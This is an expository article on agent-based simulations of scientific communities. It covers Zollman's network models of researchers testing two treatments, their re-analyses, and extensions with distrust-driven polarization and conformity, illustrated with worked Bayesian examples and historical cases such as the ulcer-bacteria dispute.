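# Agent-based models of scientific communities: does social learning make science more reliable?

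## What an agent-based model of science contains

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many individuals, called agents, each follow set rules while the modeller observes what the group does. Social scientists began using the method in the 1970s and 1980s to study how neighbourhoods segregate and how cooperation arises. In a model of a scientific community, the agents represent scientists. They run experiments on an artificial world, form beliefs or theories about it, hear from one another and change their minds. Philosophers, economists and cognitive scientists build such models to find out when a research community settles on the truth or on a mistake.

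Much depends on how the agents influence one another, and real scientists have to rely on each other's work. Martins (2018) observes in *Modelling Epistemic Systems* that even a researcher who programs a small simulation alone often uses other people's software and trusts it to work. Some of this reliance helps. When an independent group repeats an experiment and gets the same result, error and fraud both become less likely. But influence can also lead people away from the best answer. Social learning means learning from other agents by receiving their data, beliefs, theories or methods. The question is when it makes a community more reliable, so that its accepted theories match the facts more often and more closely.

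To test whether social learning makes science more reliable, a modeller has to specify a ground truth for the agents to discover, a way of gathering evidence about it, a channel of social learning, and a measure of success. Dunja Šešelja's survey *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023) lists further choices, such as whether an agent represents one scientist or a whole laboratory.

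### A world with a known answer

The ground truth is the set of facts about the simulated world, which the modeller fixes and the agents never see directly. In the simplest models it is a single fact, such as which of two medical treatments cures more patients. In others it is a landscape, where each point represents an approach to a research topic and its height represents the value of that approach. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) give their agents a space of three to eight variables in which some regions follow a regular pattern and the rest is noise. The agents have to work out which regions follow a pattern.

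Real scientists can't check a theory directly against the truth, only against the data they have or against stand-ins for truth such as simplicity and coherence. Dozens of physicists once reported detecting N-rays, a form of radiation that turned out not to exist. Anyone who studies such episodes has to judge past theories by present ones, which may have faults of their own. A modeller avoids this problem because, as Martins points out, the programmer chooses which theory is best in the agents' world. The programmer can also address the old sceptical worry that the future may not resemble the past, either by writing a world whose laws never change or by changing them halfway through and seeing how the agents cope. However, a result about an artificial world initially applies only to that world, and philosophers dispute how much such idealised results reveal about real laboratories.

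Simulation also separates influences that occur together in real life. When a young researcher takes up a famous laboratory's theory, an observer will struggle to tell how much the theory's merits and the laboratory's fame each contributed. Louis and Dubova leave fame out of their model, so their agents respond to how well a theory seems to perform and not to who holds it. In *Modelling Scientific Communities*, O'Connor (2023) gives a more general reason for modelling, which is that science is spread across so many people, places and years that it is hard to study with empirical methods alone. O'Connor still recommends using most of these models together with empirical work.

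Agents learn about their world through noisy experiments. *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* (Assaad, 2025) uses a very simple set-up with one hypothesis, which is true. In each round, every agent runs one test, which supports the hypothesis with a fixed frequency $f$ and counts against it otherwise. Each agent has a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.5. A favourable test multiplies the odds on the hypothesis by $f/(1-f)$, and an unfavourable test divides them by the same amount, as Bayes' theorem requires. With $f = 0.6$, one favourable test raises the credence from 0.5 to 0.6, a second raises it to about 0.69, and an unfavourable one then returns it to 0.6. A handful of tests settles the matter when $f = 0.9$, but a hundred may not be enough when $f = 0.51$.

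Assaad's agents receive a new test every round, whatever they believe. In many other models, an agent's beliefs determine what evidence she gathers. A doctor who has given up on a treatment collects no more data about it, so a community that drops a good idea too early may never discover its mistake.

### Nine judges

A small example shows why social learning can cut either way. Nine judges must decide whether a defendant is guilty. Each has a private clue that points to the right verdict 60% of the time, and the clues are independent. If each judge votes by her own clue, the majority is right with probability

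$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{9-k}\approx 0.73.$$

The majority verdict of nine mediocre judges is therefore fairly reliable. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published the general result that if voters are independent and each is more likely right than wrong, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. Both conditions matter. For example, if nine independent judges are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right about 27% of the time.

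Now suppose that the other eight judges copy the first. The vote is unanimous, and it is right 60% of the time. An outsider who sees the vote will think the case overwhelming, although the court has used only one of its nine clues.

Suppose instead that the judges share all nine clues and each counts them herself. Every judge then reaches the verdict that most of the clues support and is right 73% of the time, compared with 60% alone. This is also social learning, and it makes each judge more reliable.

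Verdicts can stop adding information even when no judge is lazy or servile. Suppose the judges announce their verdicts in turn, and each weighs her own clue against the verdicts she has heard, following her own clue in a tie. If the first two both say "guilty", the third does best to agree even if her clue points the other way, because two clues outweigh one. The fourth judge therefore learns nothing new from the third's verdict and is in the same position. Economists call this an information cascade. The court is right about 69% of the time, which is better than a single judge but worse than a verdict based on all the clues.

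People who never influence one another may still not make independent judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), they tend to err together when they share evidence, concepts or methods. If nine laboratories use the same faulty instrument, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears.

### Data exchange and theory adoption

Models of science should distinguish data exchange from theory adoption. In data exchange, agents pass on observations or experimental results, as the judges who shared clues did, and each receiver interprets them alone. In theory adoption, an agent takes over all or part of another agent's theory, approach or choice, as the judges who copied a verdict did. Receivers may draw different conclusions from the same data, while an adopter may get a conclusion without the evidence behind it.

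Louis and Dubova model data exchange and theory adoption as separate steps. In the first, pairs of agents swap the data from their latest experiments. In the second, the model picks an agent, favoring those whose theories fit the collected data badly, and matches it with another whose theory fits better. The theories are small neural networks, and the agent with the worse fit copies some of the other network's internal units. Each unit detects one regularity, so copying one is roughly like borrowing a single equation from a colleague while keeping the rest of one's own framework.

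Agents can also communicate in ways that fall between sharing data and sharing theories, such as telling others what they believe. Assaad compared three channels with no communication under identical conditions, using groups of ten agents over a hundred rounds. Some agents shared their raw test results. Some averaged the credence their own evidence supported with their neighbours' mean credence, weighting the two equally. Others gave testimony, a bare yes or no on the hypothesis, which each receiver counted as if it were one more test result.

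When agents read the evidence correctly, sharing raw results worked best, averaging came second, and both beat not communicating. Only testimony led groups to agree on a falsehood, sometimes in conditions where isolated agents would all have found the truth. A few unlucky tests at the start push some agents' credence below 0.5, and they report "no". Their neighbours treat these reports as evidence and begin to report "no" too. Soon the reports outnumber the tests, and later favourable results make no difference. This model of testimony is crude, because real scientists give reasons and their listeners learn whom to trust. Assaad also concludes that yes-or-no reports are too coarse a model of scientific communication.

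Exchanging data is not always the safer choice. Assaad also gave each agent a bias, so that some overrated favourable evidence and others underrated it. When the tests were only weakly informative, sharing raw results did worse than not communicating, because more data moved agents who misread it towards the wrong answer faster. Averaging did best, because the individual errors partly cancelled out.

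### What counts as success

Every simulation involves chance, so modellers run each one many times. They may then measure how quickly the community reaches an answer, or the share of runs in which it ends up agreeing on the truth. Where theories can be better or worse instead of simply true or false, they may measure the average quality of the community's theories or the quality of the best one.

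These measures can rank methods differently. Assaad scores each agent by $1-(1-P)^2$, where $P$ is the agent's credence in the true hypothesis, and averages the scores. An agent certain of the truth scores 1, an undecided agent 0.75 and an agent certain of the falsehood 0. A method that makes the whole group certain of the truth in half the runs and certain of the falsehood in the other half therefore averages 0.5, which is lower than the 0.75 of a group that always stays undecided. The first method would rank higher if we counted only the share of runs that end in agreement on the truth.

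Louis and Dubova similarly found that the average and the best theories responded differently to social learning. In 2,301 simulations, they varied success bias, a preference for learning from those whose theories appear to perform best. Stronger success bias was associated with better theories in the bottom quarter and worse ones in the top quarter, while the average hardly changed. Which of these measures should count depends on the science. One excellent theory is enough to find the structure of a molecule, provided that others recognise it, whereas patients are better served if no doctor holds a terrible theory.

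The agents cannot use any measure that depends on the ground truth. Louis and Dubova therefore distinguish perceived success, which is how well a theory fits the data that agents have collected, from actual success, which is how well it fits the ground truth. When perceived success persistently exceeds actual success, they call this an illusion of understanding.

### Where the models came from

The field began with models worked out by hand. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) asked whether perfectly rational scientists might do badly as a community. He imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule, with two methods to choose from. They all agree that one method is more promising, so they all use it, and nobody finds the structure.

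In one version of Kitcher's model, a method with $n$ people working on it succeeds with probability $p(1-e^{-kn})$, where $p$ is the highest probability the method can reach and $k$ measures how quickly additional people bring it closer to $p$. In an example with twenty chemists and two methods, $p$ is 0.5 for one method and 0.4 for the other, and $k = 0.2$ for both. If the chemists care only about the truth and all choose the better method, the community succeeds 49% of the time. If eleven work on the better method and nine on the other, it succeeds 78% of the time, on Kitcher's simplifying assumption that the two methods never both succeed. If the chemists instead care only about a prize, which each person on the winning method is equally likely to receive, some move to the less crowded method for a better chance at it. They settle at twelve and eight, and the community succeeds 77% of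 the time.

Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), gave a related explanation of why science rewards only the first person to make a discovery. He argued that this rule helps to spread scientists across research programmes in a way that benefits society. Both arguments rest on strong idealisations. Kitcher's chemists, for instance, know each method's chance of success. Muldoon and Weisberg, in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, used simulations to relax such assumptions and found that the outcomes reversed under some conditions.

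Simulation suits these problems because it can handle agents who differ from one another and change as they interact. The sociologist Nigel Gilbert published an agent-based model of science in 1997, aiming to reproduce known patterns in the growth of publications and the spread of citations. Philosophers of science followed about ten years later. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009), Weisberg and Muldoon simulated scientists searching a landscape of research approaches, where some followed approaches others had already explored and some avoided them.

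Kitcher's chemists choose where to work, but they learn nothing from one another's results. The learning component of agent-based models of science came from economics. In *Learning from Neighbours*, Bala and Goyal (1998) studied agents who repeatedly choose among actions with unknown payoffs and learn from their own results and those of their neighbours. They proved that if a chain of links connects everyone to everyone else, all agents earn the same payoff in the long run. Whether that payoff is the best available depends partly on who observes whom.

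The working-paper version of *Learning from Neighbors* (Bala and Goyal, 1996) gives an example in which adding links can leave a society worse off. Infinitely many agents stand in a line, and each observes the agent on either side. They choose between a familiar action and an untried one, which is better and which they all favour at first. With only these links, the society adopts the better action. The example then adds a "Royal Family", a few agents whom everybody watches. If the royals have a run of bad luck with the untried action, their results can outweigh everything that people have learned locally. Everyone then goes back to the familiar action, nobody produces any more evidence about the better one, and the mistake becomes permanent. In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman replaced the infinite society with small communities of scientists and asked how the network between them affects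 their chances of settling on the better theory.

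## Scientists testing two treatments and sharing results

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman used a model from Bala and Goyal to study which pattern of links between researchers most often leads a small community to the better of two treatments for the same disease. The researchers all know that the old treatment works half the time. They don't know whether the new one works slightly more often, with probability $0.5+e$, or slightly less often, with probability $0.5-e$. In each round, every researcher gives $n$ patients the treatment she currently favours. She then updates her credence that the new treatment is better, using her own results and those of the colleagues she has links to.

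The researchers can learn whether the new treatment is better only by using it. They expect the old one to cure half their patients either way, so further results from it don't change their credences. If everyone gives up the new treatment, they will never learn whether it is better. Statisticians call choices of this kind bandit problems, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler can learn how often a machine pays out only by playing it, and each play used to learn about one machine could have gone to the machine that looks best.

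The researchers never try a treatment they think is worse just to learn about it. Zollman later defended this assumption by arguing that universities and funders reward present success, which makes scientists short-sighted about large choices such as research method. He also argued that scientists have a reason to leave exploration to colleagues, because a colleague's result teaches them as much as their own and requires no sacrifice from them.

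### What one bad batch does

Suppose that $k$ of the $n$ patients in a batch recover on the new treatment. The probability of that result is proportional to $(0.5+e)^k(0.5-e)^{n-k}$ if the new treatment is better, and to $(0.5-e)^k(0.5+e)^{n-k}$ if it is worse. By Bayes' theorem, anyone who sees the batch multiplies her odds on the new treatment by the ratio of the two:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\left(\frac{0.5+e}{0.5-e}\right)^{2k-n}.$$

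The exponent is the number of successes minus the number of failures, so a batch that splits evenly changes nothing.

Suppose $e=0.05$, $n=10$, and the new treatment is better. A researcher with credence 0.55 tries it on ten patients, and only three recover. The exponent is $-4$, which multiplies her odds by about 0.45. Her credence falls to about 0.35, and she goes back to the old treatment. Colleagues who see her results and had a credence below about 0.69 will also choose the old treatment, unless other results outweigh them. Even though the new treatment works 55% of the time, about one batch in ten will have three or fewer recoveries by chance.

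Zollman illustrates the danger with four researchers whose credences that a new treatment is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The treatment is in fact better, and the two optimists test it. Each gets a mildly discouraging result, which has probability 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. When all four hear both results, their credences fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody now favours the new treatment, so nobody tests it again. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her credence would still have been about 0.56. She would have run another experiment, which might have corrected the error.

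The nine judges received their clues regardless of what they believed, but the four researchers keep getting evidence only while at least one of them thinks the new treatment is worth trying. Sharing results makes each researcher better informed, but it can also lead all of them to give up on the new treatment, and then no one collects more evidence about it.

The community can settle on the wrong treatment only when the new one is better. If the new treatment is worse, anyone who keeps using it keeps gathering evidence against it, so the community always returns to the old one eventually. In that case, the links between scientists affect only how long the return takes.

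### Cycles, wheels and complete networks

Zollman compared three networks in communities of up to about ten people. In a cycle, the researchers form a ring and each sees the results of two neighbours. In a wheel, one member of the ring is also linked to everyone else, like Bala and Goyal's royal family. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. He set the new treatment's success rate at 0.501 and the batch size at 1,000, and drew each starting credence at random between 0 and 1. He ran the simulation 10,000 times for each network. A run ended when everyone had returned to the old treatment or when everyone was more than 99.99% sure that the new one was better.

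At every network size, the cycle found the better treatment most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. With ten researchers, the cycle succeeded about 97% of the time and the complete network about 89%. The order was reversed for speed, with the complete network fastest and the cycle slowest. Complete networks got faster as they grew, because every additional researcher supplied data to all the others, while cycles and wheels got slower.

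To check that these three shapes were not special, Zollman tested every possible network of three to six people. The best predictor of success was density, the share of possible links that exist, and denser networks were less reliable. Networks also did worse when a researcher's neighbours were linked to one another. How unequally the links were spread made no difference. The wheel therefore does worse than the cycle because it has more links, not because one researcher is linked to everyone. Among six-person networks, success rates ranged from 80% to 90%, and the average time to success ranged from 200 to 1,400 rounds. Sometimes a slightly more reliable network took much longer to succeed.

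Zollman attributed the difference to what he called inertia. He compared the complete six-person network with the most reliable one of the same size. After disappointing results from the new treatment, about four times as many people switched treatments in the complete network as in the other. When only one person was still testing the new treatment, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it a round later.

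In the complete network, everyone sees the same results and multiplies her odds by the same number, so the researcher who starts out most optimistic stays the most optimistic. The community gives up the new treatment when she does, and it fails if that treatment really is better. If she starts with credence $c$ that the new treatment is better, her odds against it are $(1-c)/c$. When it really is better, Bayesian updating keeps these odds the same on average from one round to the next. In the long run they end either near 0, if she becomes certain of the truth, or at about 1, if she gives up. For the average to stay at $(1-c)/c$, she must give up with a probability of about $(1-c)/c$, which is about one time in nine if she starts at 0.9.

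With $N$ researchers whose credences start at random, these probabilities average about $1/(N-1)$. Ten researchers should fail about one time in nine, which matches the 89% success rate in the simulations. This estimate is based on the assumption that each batch moves opinion only a little. When batches are more informative, the community fails less often, because a researcher who gives up has usually seen strong evidence against the treatment, and misleading evidence of that strength is rare.

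In a cycle, researchers see different results, so their credences drift apart. One researcher's unlucky results reach only her two neighbours, and the community keeps testing the new treatment as long as anyone still believes it is better. That person's later results can then persuade the others one neighbour at a time, which is why the cycle is slow to reach agreement.

Kitcher's chemists divided their labour because they wanted a prize, but Zollman's researchers do so without that motive, because each works on the treatment they think best and they have seen different evidence. Zollman therefore recommended more isolated researchers for fields where accuracy matters most, and well-connected ones for fields that need an answer quickly or whose first guesses are probably close to the truth.

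The researchers also learn only from their neighbours' patient results, not from their neighbours' choice of treatment. When a colleague keeps using the new treatment after a poor batch, a researcher who considered that choice could guess that she has seen encouraging results elsewhere.

### Stubborn researchers

In the 2007 model, everyone knows the old treatment's success rate exactly and knows that the new one has just two possible rates. Zollman dropped both assumptions in a 2010 version. Researchers must estimate the success rates of two methods, and either rate could be anything from 0 to 1. A researcher's beliefs about each method are described by a beta distribution, a curve over the possible success rates whose shape depends on two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Her best estimate is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and the sum $\alpha+\beta$ measures how firmly she holds it. After $s$ successes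 in $n$ trials, she adds $s$ to $\alpha$ and $n-s$ to $\beta$. A researcher who starts with $\alpha=\beta=4$ estimates a rate of 0.5, and eight successes in twelve trials raise her estimate to 0.6. If she starts with $\alpha=\beta=50$, the same results raise it only to 0.52.

Researchers can still get stuck on the worse method. Suppose a researcher correctly believes that one method works 75% of the time, but thinks the other works 25% of the time when it really works 80% of the time. She uses the method she rates higher, her results confirm her estimate of it, and she never discovers her mistake about the other.

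Zollman set the true rates at 0.5 and 0.499 and ran the simulation for 10,000 rounds of 1,000 trials each. He first drew starting values between 0 and 4 for $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so a single batch of data easily outweighed them. The cycle again did better than the wheel, which did better than the complete network.

He then made the researchers in seven-person networks more stubborn by raising the upper limit on the starting values. With a limit of 1,000, little changed. At about 3,000, the three networks did almost equally well. At still higher limits the order reversed, and the complete network did by far the best. Stubborn researchers don't abandon a good method after a few bad batches, so they no longer need protection from one another's results. But they need a lot of evidence before they will agree, and the cycle delivers it too slowly. Many communities that were stubborn and poorly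 connected had still not agreed on a method when the simulation stopped.

Zollman concluded that communities need transient diversity, which is disagreement that lasts long enough for rival theories to be tested and then gives way to consensus. Either limited communication or stubbornness can produce it, but a community with both may never reach consensus.

Frey and Šešelja, in *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models of Scientific Inquiry?* (2018), point out, however, that the reversal depends on when the simulation stops. If it runs long enough, stubborn researchers in all three networks end up with the better theory, because someone is always still testing it. Combining stubbornness with poor communication therefore causes delay rather than permanent error. The delay is long, though. Each of Zollman's researchers had run ten million trials by the cut-off,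 and he reasonably counted a community still divided at that point as having failed.

### Bacteria and stomach ulcers

Zollman introduced the 2010 version with an example from the history of medicine. In 1875 two bacteriologists, Bottcher and Letulle, argued that bacteria cause peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. At almost the same time, other researchers began to suspect excess stomach acid. Both hypotheses had supporters until 1954, when the prominent gastroenterologist Palmer published a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients. He found no bacteria living in the stomach and attributed earlier sightings to contamination. Most researchers then dropped the bacterial hypothesis.

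A few people carried on. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, by all reports successfully, but he could not publish his results and the authorities eventually fined him. In 1979 Robin Warren saw the bacteria in a human stomach. His colleague Barry Marshall grew so frustrated with the sceptics that he drank a solution of the bacteria, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. In 2005 Warren and Marshall received a Nobel Prize for discovering that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, is the main cause of ulcers.

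In Zollman's view, the individual scientists are hard to fault, since they accepted a large and careful study over scattered reports contradicting it. He suggested that medicine might have done better if Palmer's result had reached fewer people, or if more researchers had been too committed to the bacterial hypothesis to believe it. But if both had been true, he added, doctors might still be arguing about the cause of ulcers.

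The model fits this history loosely. Its misleading results come from bad luck, which more trials will correct, whereas Palmer's came from his use of a Gram stain, which shows *H. pylori* poorly. Warren used a silver stain, which shows it well. Another thousand biopsies with a Gram stain would probably have misled the field again. Medicine needed someone to try a different technique, and a sparser network would have helped only if it had left somebody with a reason to do so. In *Exploring Scientific Inquiry via Agent-Based Modeling*, Šešelja values Zollman's model as a proof of possibility in the theory of scientific rationality, not as an explanation of particular episodes. The model does establish that a community of rational, honest researchers can do worse when each has more information.

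### When the effect disappears

In 2007 Zollman wrote that the order of his three networks stayed the same however much the treatments differed. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, tested this by running the model over a much wider range of settings. They varied the success rate of the better treatment from 0.501 to 0.7, the size of the community from 4 to 100, and the size of each batch from one patient to several thousand, and ran the model at least 10,000 times at each setting. They called the cycle's advantage over the complete network the "Zollman effect".

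With ten researchers and batches of 1,000 patients, the advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment's success rate was 0.51, and it disappeared at success rates of 0.525 and above. The reason is the chance that a single batch will mislead the researchers. The table gives this chance as the probability that fewer than half of 1,000 patients recover on a treatment that is better than the old one.

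| Success rate of the new treatment | Chance that a batch of 1,000 misleads | Cycle's advantage with ten researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 46% | about 8 percentage points |
| 0.51 | 25% | under 2 percentage points |
| 0.525 | 5% | none |

When the better treatment's success rate is 0.501, a batch of 1,000 patients is hardly better than a coin toss at identifying it. At 0.525, a single batch usually identifies it, and pooled batches almost always do. When five researchers pool their results, the share of their 5,000 patients who recover falls below half in only about one round in 5,000. A complete network then has almost no misleading results to spread, and the cycle's missing links only slow learning.

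The effect was larger when researchers tested treatments on smaller batches of patients. Rosenstock and colleagues found that researchers need about the same total number of patients to reach agreement whatever the batch size. With small batches, they change their minds more often, and each time they risk acting on a short unlucky streak. In a large batch, much of the bad luck averages out before anyone acts on it.

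The effect was smaller in larger communities, even with the tiny difference between treatments that Zollman had used. With 100 researchers, the complete network found the better treatment in 99.12% of runs and the cycle in all of them. The complete network took 20 rounds on average, and the cycle took 1,977. Reducing communication improved reliability by less than one percentage point but made the process take nearly a hundred times as long. The calculation above predicts a similar failure rate for the complete network, since $1/(N-1)$ is about 1% for 100 researchers. In a community that large, someone almost always starts out so confident in the better treatment that bad luck is unlikely to make her abandon it.

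The cycle never did worse than the complete network in these simulations, so Zollman's ranking held wherever a difference could be detected. But Rosenstock and colleagues found that the difference matters only when learning is hard, because the treatments are nearly equal, there are few researchers or the batches are small.

In medicine, some of the errors that a sparse network prevents would be minor. A community that keeps a treatment with a success rate of 0.5 instead of one with 0.501 loses one cure per thousand patients. For a common disease that is still a lot of people, and a theorist may care which of two theories is true even if they succeed almost equally often. But when one treatment is far better than the other, a complete network will nearly always find it, and sooner than a sparse one.

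Rosenstock and colleagues also found it odd that the advice to communicate less applies only where good data are scarce, since following it means ignoring some of the little data scientists have. They suggested keeping all the data and changing what researchers do with it. Researchers can require more evidence before they accept or reject a theory, as some social scientists have begun to do after finding that many published results could not be replicated. They can also be stubborn or exploratory enough to keep testing a theory that looks slightly worse.

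Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman examined exploration in a related model in 2016. Eight researchers choose between a safe option that always pays 0 and a risky one that pays 1 on average but varies widely. They usually take whichever has paid more so far, but with a small probability they try the other. When they rarely explore, researchers in the cycle earn more than those in the complete network. When they explore often, those in the complete network earn more, because somebody is always trying the neglected option and everyone sees the result. Rosenstock and colleagues re-ran this model too, using exploration rates of 5% and 35%. At both rates, the gap between the networks shrank when they made the risky option's payoff larger or less variable. This part of their re-analysis covered far fewer settings than the rest.

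Zollman's conclusion may not hold even for difficult questions, although these results are consistent with it there. In separate work, Frey and Šešelja replaced some of the idealised assumptions in the 2010 version of his model with more realistic ones, and sparse networks had no advantage even in some typical cases of difficult inquiry. They conclude that nobody should apply Zollman's result to a real field without first showing that the field meets the conditions under which the result holds.

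This is a more serious objection than the one from Rosenstock and colleagues. If the effect depended only on how hard the question is, we could often tell whether it applies to a field by checking for small samples and closely matched theories. But if it also depends on how the modeller represents success, communication and choice of theory, knowing that a question is hard is not enough to predict that less communication would help. Models in which scientists exchange arguments instead of results have also failed to reproduce the effect, although some laboratory experiments with people have found a similar one.

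### Keeping rival theories alive

The case for transient diversity is stronger than the case for sparse networks. Rosenstock and colleagues found that transient diversity was beneficial in all the models they examined. When scientists can learn about a theory only by working on it, their community will sometimes abandon the better theory unless someone, for whatever reason, persists through bad results. Sparse communication is only one way to produce that persistence, and it also slows the spread of useful results.

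Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a survey of research on how networks shape belief, now states the claim more narrowly. He accepts that the value of diversity depends critically on how hard the problem is, citing the 2017 re-analysis. When one option is plainly better, individuals will probably find it on their own. For harder problems, he lists several things that can preserve diversity, including sparse networks, unreasonably strong initial opinions, ignoring part of the community, and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Many of these have a serious drawback, since preserving disagreement also delays consensus, and some are likely to split a community into opposing camps.

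It would be simpler if scientists explored more, but Zollman explains why self-interested researchers will tend to explore too little. Exploration is a public good, because the person who tries the less promising option bears the burden while everyone who sees her results benefits. Kitcher's prize would reward exploration without requiring anyone to withhold data, and so would a funding agency that reserved money for unfashionable hypotheses.

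The problem also depends on evidence ceasing to arrive when people lose interest. In Assaad's simulation, tests kept arriving even after a run of misleading results, and an agent who shared raw data with four neighbours drew on 500 tests over a hundred rounds instead of 100. Similarly, a survey telescope records the sky whatever theory an astronomer holds, and a hospital registry collects outcomes for whatever treatments doctors use. But laboratory sciences usually produce no data on a hypothesis that nobody works on, so Zollman's worry applies mainly to fields of that kind.

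More exchange can also do harm when nobody has to choose what to test, but for a different reason. Stein, Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Free information disrupts even Bayesian crowds*, simulated 100 honest agents who each began with one piece of evidence about which of two answers was right. The agents knew how accurate each piece was, and updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule as they met and passed evidence on. The simulation varied how much evidence they could pass on at each meeting and how strongly they preferred to meet others who agreed with them.

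When agents met at random, more exchange was better, and the whole group moved towards the right answer. When agents mostly met others like themselves, the group did worst with unlimited exchange and split into two confident camps. With tight limits on exchange, the group did moderately well in either case. Most of the harm was to agents whose first piece of evidence had been misleading. Even in the worst setting, agents were better informed on average at the end than at the start.

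These agents go wrong because those who lean towards one answer mostly pass on evidence for it, and their listeners already lean the same way. Losing faith in a theory does not make them stop gathering evidence, since each gets her only observation at the start. In Zollman's hard cases, people do better if they hear less from one another or hold on to their views for longer, whereas Stein and colleagues found that free exchange worked best, provided that the agents also met people who disagreed with them.

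## Distrust, conformity and selective reporting

In Zollman's model, researchers report every result, trust their neighbours' results and act on their own beliefs. Real scientists sometimes doubt one another's data, conform to their peers, or see only the results that someone wants them to see. Several philosophers have added such behaviour to the model, and in most of their variants the community is less reliable.

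### Doubting colleagues who disagree

O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, asked whether a community could split permanently even if all its members wanted the truth and saw the same data. They kept Zollman's 2007 set-up, with a complete network and a new treatment that is in fact better. Their only change was to make each researcher trust a colleague's results less the further apart their credences are. Many people would defend this habit. A scientist can't repeat every experiment she reads about, and if she thinks a colleague is wrong about the main question, she has some reason to doubt his methods too.

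Let $d$ be the distance between the two credences, and let $m$ set how quickly trust falls with distance. If the listener gave a result $E$ the probability $P(E)$ before she heard of it, then afterwards she gives it the probability

$$P'(E)=1-\min(1,\,dm)\,\bigl(1-P(E)\bigr).$$

When $d=0$, she is certain that the result is genuine. When $dm$ is 1 or more, $P'(E)=P(E)$, so the report makes no difference to her. She then updates by Jeffrey's rule, an extension of Bayes' theorem to uncertain evidence. For $dm$ up to 1, the algebra simplifies to

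$$\text{new credence}=(1-dm)\times\text{credence if she fully believed the result}+dm\times\text{old credence}.$$

Suppose the new treatment works 60% of the time, $m=2$, and an optimist and a sceptic have credences of 0.6 and 0.3. The optimist treats ten patients and seven recover, which raises her credence to 0.88. The sceptic would move to 0.68 if she fully believed the result. But $d=0.3$, so $dm=0.6$ and she moves only 40% of the way, to 0.45. Both are now closer to the truth, but the gap between them has grown from 0.30 to 0.43, and the sceptic will give the optimist's next result only 14% of its full weight.

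If $m=2.5$, the same result moves the sceptic only to 0.40. The gap is then 0.49, which makes $dm$ greater than 1, so she ignores whatever the optimist reports next. She prefers the old treatment, so she produces no evidence about the new one. The optimist keeps testing the new one and will probably become certain that it is better, while the sceptic stays at 0.40. The good result separated them because it raised the optimist's credence more than the sceptic's. In a larger community, colleagues with credences in between may still influence the sceptic, but the same results push them towards certainty too, and then she ignores them as well.

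O'Connor and Weatherall simulated communities of 2 to 20 researchers with values of $m$ from 0 to 3. Without distrust, every run ended in consensus, usually on the truth. Across all their settings, 40% of runs ended in true consensus, 10% in false consensus and 50% in a permanent split, with some researchers more than 99% sure of the truth and the rest preferring the worse treatment. They warn against taking these percentages too seriously, since the results depend on the settings chosen. They also count a community as split even if only one member holds out. The more informative result is that as $m$ rose, splits became more common and a larger share of researchers ended up with the false belief.

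A permanent split requires that some researchers ignore others completely. When $m$ was 1, everyone kept a little influence on everyone else and the community always eventually agreed, though this took two or three times as long as without distrust. O'Connor and Weatherall tried several other formulas for trust and again found stable splits only when trust fell to zero at some distance. In a harsher version, researchers treat a report from a distant colleague as evidence for the opposite conclusion. Sceptics then become almost certain of the falsehood, and usually more people end up wrong.

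O'Connor and Weatherall compare the model with the dispute over chronic Lyme disease. Most physicians think the infection doesn't persist after a short course of antibiotics, and they cite controlled trials in which longer courses didn't help. A minority of physicians treat patients for months and believe the trials were done by people close to the insurance industry. Both sides seem to want to help patients. The model shows that mutual distrust could be enough to keep such a dispute going, but not that it did so here. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest asking independent researchers, whose views are less distant from either side's, to review the evidence.

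*Scientific Polarization* covers one question at a time. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) extends the model to agents who hold several beliefs and use all of them to decide whom to trust, so two agents who disagree about one question may trust each other less on another.

### Matching the neighbours

A researcher may also believe the evidence but not act on it. In the early 1700s Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, an English aristocrat living in Turkey, had her son variolated against smallpox. Variolation meant putting pus from an infection into a small scratch, which usually caused a mild illness followed by immunity. Her physician, Charles Maitland, had overseen the procedure and knew it worked, but in England he hesitated to perform it in front of other physicians.

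Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, added this kind of pressure to the two-treatment model. As in Zollman's 2010 version, each researcher estimates the success rates of treatments A and B. She then adds a reward for matching her neighbours, so her rating of A is

$$u_A=k(a-b)+\frac{\alpha_A}{\alpha_A+\beta_A},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of neighbours who used A and B in the last round, $k$ measures how much she cares about matching them, and the fraction is her estimate of A's success rate. She rates B in the same way, with $k(b-a)$ as the social term, and uses the treatment with the higher rating. She still reports her results honestly.

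In the main simulations, B worked 55% of the time and A 50%. With $k=0.0005$, even nine unanimous neighbours shift the comparison by less than 0.01, so evidence of the real difference of 0.05 can outweigh their influence. With $k=0.1$, a majority of one among the neighbours shifts it by 0.2, four times the real difference. In randomly drawn networks of ten researchers, everyone ended up using the better treatment in 96% of runs with $k=0.0005$ and 55% with $k=0.1$.

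A community that cared only about agreement would choose the better of two treatments about half the time, so 55% is little better than chance. The harm from conformity is clearer with more options. At $k=0.5$, researchers settled on the best of three treatments 34% of the time and the best of five 19% of the time, both about what random choice would give. Without conformity, they found the best of five more than 88% of the time.

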